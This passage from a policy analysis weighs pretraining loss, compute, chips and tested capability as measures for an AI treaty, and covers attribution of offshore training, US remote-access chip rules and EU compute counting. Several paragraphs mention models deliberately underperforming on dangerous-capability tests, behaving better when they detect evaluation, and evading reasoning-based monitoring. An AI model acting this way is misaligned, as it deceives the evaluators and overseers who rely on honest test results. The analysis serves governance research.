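where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability for each one. Suppose a model gives 50%, 80% and 10% to three tokens that turn out to be correct. Its loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 3, or about 1.07. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is another way of writing the same thing, and its logarithm equals the loss.

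Pachocki proposed loss as a measure that developers could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). He describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge amount of data. If that is right, loss summarizes general ability before anyone knows which abilities will appear. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't top out as ordinary tests do.

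He published OpenAI's figures in support. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, a model would enter Pachocki's range within about two and a half months.

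He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, set by loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One candidate for that milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. A treaty could use the same measurements to set a state's duties without requiring a pause.

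Different companies' losses aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token even if both companies' models predict the text equally well. If the total error on a passage is 100, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0, and one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.77. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Loss also depends on the test text, and OpenAI tested on its own computer code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset for every company. Comparability looks solvable, and easier to resolve than the objections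 in Kaplan's reply.

### Kaplan's reply and how to game loss

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's losses. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 0.225 for a model the company uses only internally. He agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. 机器之心 describes these reasons in detail.

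One omission is reinforcement learning, which made a large difference to OpenAI's models. The table compares four OpenAI models by loss and by their score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

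A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same pattern over a longer period. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, so a metric built on loss would have missed nearly all the progress made in that time.

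In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss fell much faster than before, but capability scores didn't rise correspondingly faster. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until somebody explains the mismatch, a treaty can't use a change in loss to measure a change in capability, let alone in risk.

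Kaplan also objects that developers could make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) shrinks near the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes don't have to weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't buy a model for its loss. He argues that a company that wants a lower score on a capability index, by contrast, has to make its product worse or lie.

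The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published an analysis by Larsen and colleagues two days before Kaplan's post. It gives an extreme example of gaming, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Any inspector would notice this, so Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new way of splitting text or a training goal other than predicting the next token. They want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

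They still favour a limit on loss, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They think auditors would catch the worst gaming and the standard could improve over time. That seems reasonable for a few companies under a common auditor, but treaty members amend rules slowly, and a government might prefer not to find gaming by its own companies.

Larsen and colleagues also see a danger in algorithms that developers discover but can't use under the limit. Someone could steal or leak them, and developers elsewhere could then use them. A treaty that counted low loss against states would create the same kind of stockpile of unused algorithms, which could leak in the same way.

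Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If a rule restricts only pretraining, developers may rely on smaller models and much heavier reinforcement learning, in which any mistake in the reward can teach a model bad behaviour. He reports automated audits of four Claude models that Anthropic put through later training at about the same time. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. As Kaplan concedes, this evidence is thin, because the largest model also recognised most often that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI has also reported evidence against him, finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

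Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together instead of limiting loss alone. Loss would serve as an early warning. The other measures would be capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would examine unreleased models. This would be harder to game than loss alone, but a treaty needs one figure for each state, so someone would have to decide how much each measure counts toward it.

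### Tested capability

Tests come closest to measuring what a treaty is meant to address, especially if they cover work on biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. General tests can help too. METR, for instance, gives models tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

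Companies normally want high scores on capability tests, and critics worry that they exaggerate. But if a treaty places heavier duties on a company's home state when the company scores high, the company has a reason to do badly. Three weaknesses of capability tests would help it get a low score.

The simplest way to lower a capability score is weak elicitation, which means testing a model in conditions that don't bring out its full ability. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without, and that the software around Claude in Anthropic's coding product makes it far more capable without any additional training. A developer could truthfully report a score from a test with few tools and little time to think, without making its product any worse. Kaplan's argument about the cost of lowering a capability score therefore holds only if the treaty also fixes the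 test conditions.

Another problem is deliberate underperformance. A developer could train a model to fail on dangerous tasks and reverse that training later. A model might also underperform without such training if it detects a test. Pachocki expects models to detect tests more often as loss keeps falling, so this problem would be worst for the most capable models, which matter most.

Tests also become saturated. Once a model completes nearly every task, a stronger model can't score much higher, so the scores give only a lower bound on ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) described METR's test as nearly saturated. The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set its threshold at 24 hours, the test couldn't have shown whether the model was above it.

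*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker where the work required judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Longer and more open-ended tasks leave more room for scores to rise, but people have to mark them because a computer can't, and rival states could easily dispute those marks.

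Even on a good scale, proportionally equal increases can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that it is much easier for a model to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A treaty that added the same duties for each tenfold increase would therefore treat unequal steps as equal.

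Tests may also overstate how useful models are in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work with AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Understatement is still the more serious error for a treaty, because a company or state can produce it on purpose.

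Anyone can test a released model, but companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. In November, Anthropic's internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Only evaluators with access can test such a model, and they may not be free to report everything they find. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping competitors. A treaty body whose inspectors come from competing states would face even stronger objections.

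### The case for keeping compute

The table compares the five quantities from the point of view of someone who has to build a national figure from them.

| Quantity | Adds up across a state? | Known before training? | Cheapest way to lower it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Roughly | Move work into stages that don't count | Developer; partly the company renting out the chips |
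| Chips held | Yes | Yes | Rent chips abroad | Owner, chipmaker, power supplier |
| Money spent | Yes | As a budget | Pay a sister company too little | Company, auditors, tax authorities |
| Pretraining loss | No | Only as a forecast | Worsen predictions in ways that later training repairs | Developer, or an inspector with access |
| Tested capability | No | No | Test with few tools and little time | Anyone, if the company has released the model |

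Compute's main advantage is timing. A developer has to set aside chips before a large run begins, so a government can learn of the run in time to inspect it or ask for safeguards. Loss is available only after pretraining, and test scores later still. By then the model exists, and someone may already have stolen it. Epoch AI adds that inspectors can audit compute afterwards and compare it across organisations. They can check a claim about compute against chips, electricity and rental records, but they have to check a claim about loss inside the developer's own systems.

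Epoch AI also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on computing. Kaplan's disclosure is compatible with this because his figures are for single training runs, and a developer can keep each run under 10^26 while still using an enormous amount of computing on experiments, synthetic data and reward models. His figures are strong evidence against a floor of 10^26 for each run, but much weaker evidence against counting all the computing a developer uses for research. That total is also harder to lower by moving work between stages, although it requires more reporting and a workable way to separate research from serving customers.

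A compute total can't show which state has the most dangerous model, so it would still need correcting with tests. A treaty could use compute to decide which developers to examine, then raise a state's figure if tests find a model more capable than its compute suggests. A low test score shouldn't reduce the figure, because a company can produce a low score by testing badly.

How long this would work depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the newest algorithms would cut this to about 10^26. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the requirement would fall below 10^25, the threshold Anthropic now recommends, about 15 months later.

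## Deciding which state is charged when training moves abroad

Once a treaty has settled what to count, it needs an attribution rule, which decides whose total each training run goes into. The choice hardly matters for a run that takes place entirely in one country. But a Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia on chips that belong to an American firm, then sell access to customers in Brazil. Four simple rules would each charge a different state:

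- The location rule charges the state where the chips stand, in this case Malaysia.
- The parent rule charges the state where the developer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. Here that is China.
- The ownership rule charges the home state of whoever owns the chips, the United States.
- The use rule charges the states where people use the finished model, in proportion to how much they use it. Brazil would carry the whole run.

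In the earlier three-state example, A, B and C had 12, 0 and 3 units, and heavier duties began above 10. Suppose a developer in A moves one of its 4-unit runs to a data centre in B that a company from C owns. Suppose also that people in A account for 40% of the use of every model, and people in B and C for 30% each.

| Attribution rule | A | B | C | Does A have heavier duties after the move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
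| Location of the chips | 8 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Developer's ultimate parent | 12 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Owner of the chips | 8 | 0 | 7 | No |
| Place of use | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | No, and it had none before |

Each row adds up to 15, and the developer trains the same model with the same computing. Under the location rule, a rental contract frees A from its heavier duties, and B doesn't take them on. Under the parent rule, the move doesn't change which state is charged.

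The ownership rule is practical because chipmakers know whom they sold to. But many developers own very little of the computing capacity they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI (2026) lists five American companies, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, as the largest owners of Nvidia computing. The rule would therefore charge the United States for a large share of the world's AI computing, whoever rented it. The rule is also easy to game. A developer can rent from an owner whose home state has room below the threshold, and an owner can sell its chips to a company in such a state and rent them back.

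### The comparison with carbon accounting

Climate policy has two ways of dividing up emissions that resemble the location and use rules. Production-based accounting charges a country for what its own factories, vehicles and power stations emit. Governments report their emissions this way under the UN climate treaties. Consumption-based accounting charges a country for the emissions behind everything its residents use:

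consumption-based emissions = production-based emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes (Mt), including 30 Mt from making exports, and its imports cause 50 Mt of emissions abroad. Its production-based figure is 100 Mt, and its consumption-based figure is 100 − 30 + 50 = 120 Mt. If a steel mill that emits 10 Mt and sells only to local builders moves abroad, and the builders import the same steel, the production-based figure falls to 90 Mt, but the consumption-based figure stays at 90 − 30 + 60 = 120 Mt. This is how Aichele and Felbermayr could find cuts in domestic emissions under Kyoto but not in carbon footprints.

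The use rule has the same strength, since A's figure is 6 wherever its developers train. In most other respects, it suits AI models poorly. A builder uses a steel beam once, in one place, while people in a hundred countries can use the same model at the same time. The treaty would have to split one training run among all those countries, and every new foreign user would shrink the home state's share. A developer could lower its home state's figure by giving users abroad free access. In the example, no state reaches the 10-unit threshold, so none takes on heavier duties even though the world total is 15.

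Use is also harder to measure than imports, because anyone can download a model such as Alibaba's Qwen and run it privately without leaving a customs record. For models that run in the cloud, drafters would still have to choose whether to count use where the customer is or where the chips are. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A rule based on the chips' location would charge the countries hosting those data centres for models built in China.

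An unreleased model has no outside users, so the use rule would charge it to nobody, or to the home state if staff use counts. Consumption-based accounting makes sense for carbon because buyers' demand causes the emissions and buyers can choose cleaner goods, but a chatbot user in state B has little say in how safely a company in state A trained the model.

That leaves the location and parent rules as the serious candidates, and the choice between them depends on how readily training moves.

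### Chinese companies training in Southeast Asia

The best-known evidence is a Financial Times report from November 2025, which The Irish Times republished as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies usually leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated, an arrangement that US export controls allowed at the time.

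The claim about Alibaba and ByteDance rests on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, and neither company responded to requests for comment. The report does not give the number of chips or training runs. The claim is still credible, because the practice was legal and US officials later treated it as real. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. As of August 2026, then, the US government controlled the chips' export but was still working out who was using them.

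Later estimates suggest that China has remote access to a large amount of foreign cloud computing. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts it at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. It forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that forecast was made before the United States changed its rules. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a tally of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, including estimated access to Western clouds. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work China's AI industry needs to do, came to 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guessing.

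These figures don't show how much training moved, because they don't separate training from Chinese companies' use of Southeast Asian data centres to serve overseas customers. But if even a modest part of the rented capacity went into training, a location rule would have charged Malaysia and Singapore for some of China's leading models.

### What a search for chips says about safety rules

Alibaba and ByteDance moved training abroad to get better chips, and nothing in the reporting suggests that they were escaping stricter safety rules. In a sense this was leakage from export controls, since the United States limited computing in China and some of it took place in nearby countries instead. Calculating a leakage rate would require estimating how much more these companies would have trained at home without the controls.

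For a safety treaty, the episode is better evidence about the cost of moving than about the reasons to move. The Chinese companies could lease a site from someone else and keep their headquarters where they were, so the cost of avoidance, C, was low. The value they gained, V, was access to the best training hardware, which is probably worth far more to a developer than relief from an inspection. We therefore can't infer from their behaviour how many developers would move for lighter duties.

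Developers escaping a treaty might have to move away from the chips they need. Most of the large American cloud companies' AI data centres are in the United States, so a developer that left would have less capacity to choose from. A developer with enough chips at home has much less reason to move. DeepSeek, for example, trained in China, according to the Financial Times's sources, who said it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips there before the export bans and was working closely with Huawei on domestic ones.

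Restrictions on moving data can also keep training in a country. Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data abroad, so they have to customise a model in China if the work uses a local client's data. This restriction affects later training more than pretraining, which can use public text, so a state could move the large pretraining run abroad and keep the smaller customisation run at home.

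### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026 the United States adopted something close to a parent rule for rented chips. Its export controls had previously stopped a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip but not from renting one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation from the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, applies based on who the customer is rather than where the chips are.

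Under the regulation, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to certain customers. These are customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule applies whichever country the data centre is in. Officials review applications case by case.

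If a data centre starts serving such customers after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get one or face future export restrictions. Sellers and data centres also have to check who directly or indirectly owns a customer, because one with a Singapore address may belong to a Chinese group.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The agency argues that these systems don't pose the same security threat. The exemption could be hard to enforce, because chips used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model.

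A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a two-tier system, in which local operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't.

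The United States had tried to combine the two approaches before. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that a January 2025 rule let trusted companies from allied countries build data centres in most of the world, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing outside the allied group and less than 7% in any one country outside it. The government never enforced that rule, and the new one repeals it. A treaty could still cap computing abroad, which would limit relocation directly, whichever state the treaty charges.

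### How many chips the threshold covers

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls on rented computing apply when the chips' combined "total processing performance" exceeds 12 million, whether the chips are in one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the number format.

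An Nvidia H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives it a score of 15,832, so about 758 H100s reach the threshold. It takes far fewer of the newer chips. *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, puts the B30A at half the performance of Nvidia's B300 and more than 12 times that of the H20. The H20 scores 2,368, so the B300, at more than 24 times that, scores nearly 60,000, and about 200 of them reach the threshold.

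A site at the threshold has a top speed of 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second. If a developer could use 40% of that (an assumption, since real runs vary), a run of 10^26 operations would take more than five years, and one of 10^25 a little over six months. The rule therefore rules out the largest runs but may allow a developer willing to wait to train a model at the size Anthropic now recommends as a regulatory threshold.

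### How the host countries responded

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Despite what Malaysia stood to lose, its trade minister said that operators should comply with the US rule on AI chips and that the government would pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data centre projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted Washington to clarify what the rule meant for services to third parties, and said that Malaysia had seen no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips.

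Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on December 1 that he would accept a rule that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but not a ban on Chinese companies investing there and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His remarks concerned manufacturing more than rented computing, but they suggest that a host state will resist an attribution rule if it sees the rule as a demand to turn away one country's business.

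Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for local companies (Garekar). In the same statement, the government said it does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

Before the rule appeared, Chinese firms were asking data centres about reserving capacity in case Washington tightened its controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), a blog post about a Reuters story with three unnamed sources. The rule came into force on November 19, three days after the agency filed it for public inspection.

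It is too early to know how much the rule will reduce offshore training. One source who used to manage a data centre project in Malaysia told Mustaffa that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of US technology controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that robust enforcement could raise America's computing lead over China in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. That scenario also includes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, so it doesn't isolate the effect of remote access.

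Chinese companies might also rent data centre capacity inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this. It preferred a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would treat remote access as an export and so cover renting both abroad and in the United States. The November rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it seems not to cover renting in the United States. A location rule would charge the United States for training runs that Chinese companies carried out there, while a parent rule would still charge China.

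The American approach would only partly work in a treaty. The United States can make a data centre operator in Johor ask who owns its customers because the operator needs American chips. A treaty body would have no chips to withhold, so it would need the host government to ask. Under a parent rule, the training run counts against the parent company's state, so the host government has little reason to do this.

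### Whether developers can leave altogether

A parent rule would also fail if developers moved their headquarters abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily stop its leading AI companies from leaving and probably would.

Moving controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export, and the president can tighten export controls without asking Congress. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a leading developer would need to move millions. Leaving the chips behind wouldn't help the developer much, because the US government could press chipmakers not to supply it with new ones.

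Money is another obstacle. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, in response to an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. A company that left against the government's wishes would lose American investors, and any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would avoid it. Hundreds or thousands of staff would also have to move, which nobody could keep secret, and taking the models would be a crime. Redwood expects the government to block a move even to an allied country, and concludes that companies can't credibly use the threat of leaving to prevent regulation.

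This argument is persuasive in the case of a company that wants to escape American power completely. No leading developer has tried to do so, so the argument relies on what the law allows and on a forecast of political will. Redwood also found no good estimates of where every leading company's computing is located, although planned data centres seem to be mostly in the United States.

However, a location rule fails even if the developer doesn't relocate. It can keep its headquarters, staff and bank accounts at home and rent chips abroad for a run it doesn't want counted in its home state's total. Redwood's analysis sets this case aside because a company that still relies on American cloud providers remains within the government's reach. The US government also lets American firms build overseas. Anwar mentioned a $15 billion Google project in Malaysia, and the November rule exempts American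 companies from the new licences there.

Electricity supply might limit some large training runs, but perhaps not for long. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. If each chip needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips would use 150 megawatts, less than 1% of that total. Much of this capacity is only planned, and operators may have reserved more electricity than they will use.

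The argument also depends on what the home government wants. Redwood assumes that Washington would see a departure as a loss of jobs, profits and leverage. But if a treaty charged states by where training takes place, a government in A's position would have a reason to welcome the loss of a single run, because it would shed its heavier duties and still keep the company. Most governments also lack Washington's power to cut a departing developer off from Nvidia or the world's banks.

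### Changing the parent on paper

The easiest way to defeat a parent rule is to change the parent company. Suppose the developer of one of A's 4-unit runs sets up a holding company in B, and the developer's shareholders swap their shares for shares in it. The laboratory, chips and staff all stay in A. If the treaty assigns runs only by where the top company is registered, A's figure drops from 12 to 8 and B's rises from 0 to 4, the same figures the location rule gave when the run really moved.

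The obstacles Redwood describes would stop this only if A's government chose to use its powers over transactions. It might prefer not to, since allowing the move would free it from its heavier duties and it would lose little. B could stay below the threshold and still charge a fee for the registration, much as Panama and Liberia earn money by registering other countries' ships.

Registration would be a poor test even if no one tried to game it. The parent companies of Alibaba and ByteDance are registered in the Cayman Islands, so a treaty that went by registration would charge the Caymans for some of China's strongest models. The American rule avoids this by applying whenever the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country, so a business still run from Hangzhou couldn't escape it by setting up a holding company in Singapore.

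Headquarters can move as well, at least in name. A company could hold board meetings in B and give its chief executive an office there. A treaty could make that less useful by basing headquarters on where most of the research staff and senior managers work, which costs more to change than an address. It could also keep charging the old state for several years after a company moves. A third test comes from American tax law, which since 2004 has generally treated a new foreign parent as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it.

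Some developers have no clear parent company. Companies from two states may own a joint venture equally, and a government laboratory or university consortium may have no corporate owner. The treaty could split a joint venture's training runs between the states by ownership share, but partners might then choose shares that keep both states below the threshold. Charging the full run to each partner's state would prevent this.

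Charging a run to more than one state is less of a mistake here than in carbon accounting, where countries' emissions should add up to the world total, because a duty threshold only compares each state's figure with a fixed number. If the treaty charged the relocated run to both A and B, A would stay at 12, B would rise to 4, and B would have a reason to find out what its data centres were being used for. The drawback is that foreign companies' decisions would push small host states closer to heavier duties, and some might refuse to join. A milder rule would charge only the parent's state but require the host to report the run, so that the treaty body could compare two accounts of it.

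No attribution rule can undo a move that is real in every respect. If researchers leave a company in A and found a new one in B, with new investors and rented chips, B is the right state to charge. The treaty's duties in A may have caused the move, but the new company looks the same as one that would have started in B anyway.

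## Counting a training run split across sites, companies or countries

An attribution rule can only assign training to a state if the treaty counts that training. If the treaty sets a minimum size for counting, developers have a reason to keep each piece of work below it. Similarly, American banks report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so some customers deposit $9,000 at a time to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) discusses "compute structuring" in AI.

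American law deals with structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, in two ways. Banks must add up the cash transactions they know one customer made in a day, and structuring is a crime even if the money is clean. A treaty can copy the first rule by adding up the parts of a training run. A ban on splitting runs to avoid a report would be harder to apply because it depends on the developer's purpose, and developers have innocent reasons to spread out a run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, and it is hard to find that much power in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres.

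Suppose that in the three-state example, one of A's developers splits a 4-unit run into four 1-unit parts and places one each in A, B, C and a fourth state, D, which hasn't joined the treaty. Each part is below the counting floor of 2 units.

| How the treaty counts the run | A | B | C | D | World | Does A have heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site separately | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 11 | No |
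| As one model, charged to the developer's ultimate parent | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 | Yes |
| As one model, charged by location | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 15 | No |

When the whole run moved to B, the location rule at least counted it toward B's total. If each site is counted separately, 4 of the world's 15 units go uncounted, and a parent rule can't reassign units that were never counted. Counting by model restores the world total, but if the treaty then divides the run by location, A still drops below the duty threshold of 10. Drafters therefore need sound rules for both aggregation and attribution.

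*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds through modelling that large training runs on dispersed hardware are feasible, though less efficient than runs in a single data centre. The wasted operations would raise the developer's training costs and, under a count by model, push A's figure slightly above 12, so A would gain nothing from splitting the run.

### Splitting by place, provider and stage

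A developer can split a training run across several data centres at once, all of which it may own. It can also rent from several cloud companies, none of which sees the whole run. Or it can split the run into stages, each of which further trains a partly trained model. Seferis and Fist consider splitting by stage the most practical form of structuring, since the technical work hardly changes.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates work at distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply chips and nobody is in charge. GPT-4.5 is an example of distributed training. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained on chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Decentralised models have so far scored below others of similar size,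 and as of 2025 every project still relied on some central coordination.

The difference matters for counting because the developer of a distributed run knows the total, while there might be nobody to ask about a fully decentralised one. Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful technique the volunteers develop. If so, distributed runs will affect national figures much more than decentralised ones.

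### Counting everything that went into one model

The most direct aggregation rule counts all the operations that went into one model, whoever supplied the chips, so splitting a run across places or providers doesn't change the total. Little information has to cross borders. Each host government would report an identifier for the model, the developer's ultimate parent, the number of operations and the dates. It wouldn't need the developer's code or data. However, the developer has to give the same identifier at every site, or the jobs will look unrelated to the host governments.

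A training run split by stage is harder to count, because drafters have to decide when one model ends and another begins. The EU has gone furthest in defining this. Its AI Act applies stricter duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, counted cumulatively. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and any later changes made by the same company or on its behalf count as part of the same model. A developer that combines the parameters of several models has to include the computing used for all of them.

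The count leaves out safety tests and exploratory research that only adds to what staff know. A treaty could instead count all research computing and apply the counting floor to each corporate group rather than each run. Splitting a run within a group would then not keep it out of the count, and the treaty would not have to define what counts as a model. The group would report one total with a breakdown by country. Drafters would still need a rule for models that pass from one company to another.

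The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force, so the cumulative count probably still stands. The technology lobby group CCIA had complained that the proposed amendments didn't raise an "outdated" compute threshold (Euronews, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments also wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

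A treaty couldn't copy the EU count unchanged, because the EU uses it to classify individual models and never adds the counts together. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 units of compute and makes three versions of it, each with another 0.2. Each version has a cumulative count of 4.2, and the three counts add up to 12.6, though the developer used only 4.6 units. To avoid this, a treaty could compare each model's cumulative count with the floor but count each operation only once toward the state's total.

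The same method works for a run that spans two calendar years. A run that uses 1.9 units before New Year and 1.9 after it would escape an annual count with a floor of 2. With a running total, the run crosses the floor in January and all 3.8 units count against the state. A treaty could also count a run from its start, since the EU already asks developers to estimate the total before pretraining begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed its threshold.

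The European Commission also accepts any estimate that a developer judges accurate to within 30%, which would make a national total less reliable. State A's true figure is 12, but its developers could in good faith report a total of 9.3, which is below the duty threshold. They would all have to underestimate for this to happen, but a developer that estimates every run the same way might well underestimate consistently.

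### When another company continues the training

The EU count can miss a model that one company trains and another trains further. The second company becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds 0.25 × 10^25. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. But the second company used only 28% of the original amount, so it normally takes on no duties, and the first company's model is still below the threshold.

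The Commission can deal with such cases because the one-third rule is only indicative and the Commission can place a model under the stricter duties based on the model's capabilities. A treaty body that calculates national figures would have such discretion only if the drafters granted it.

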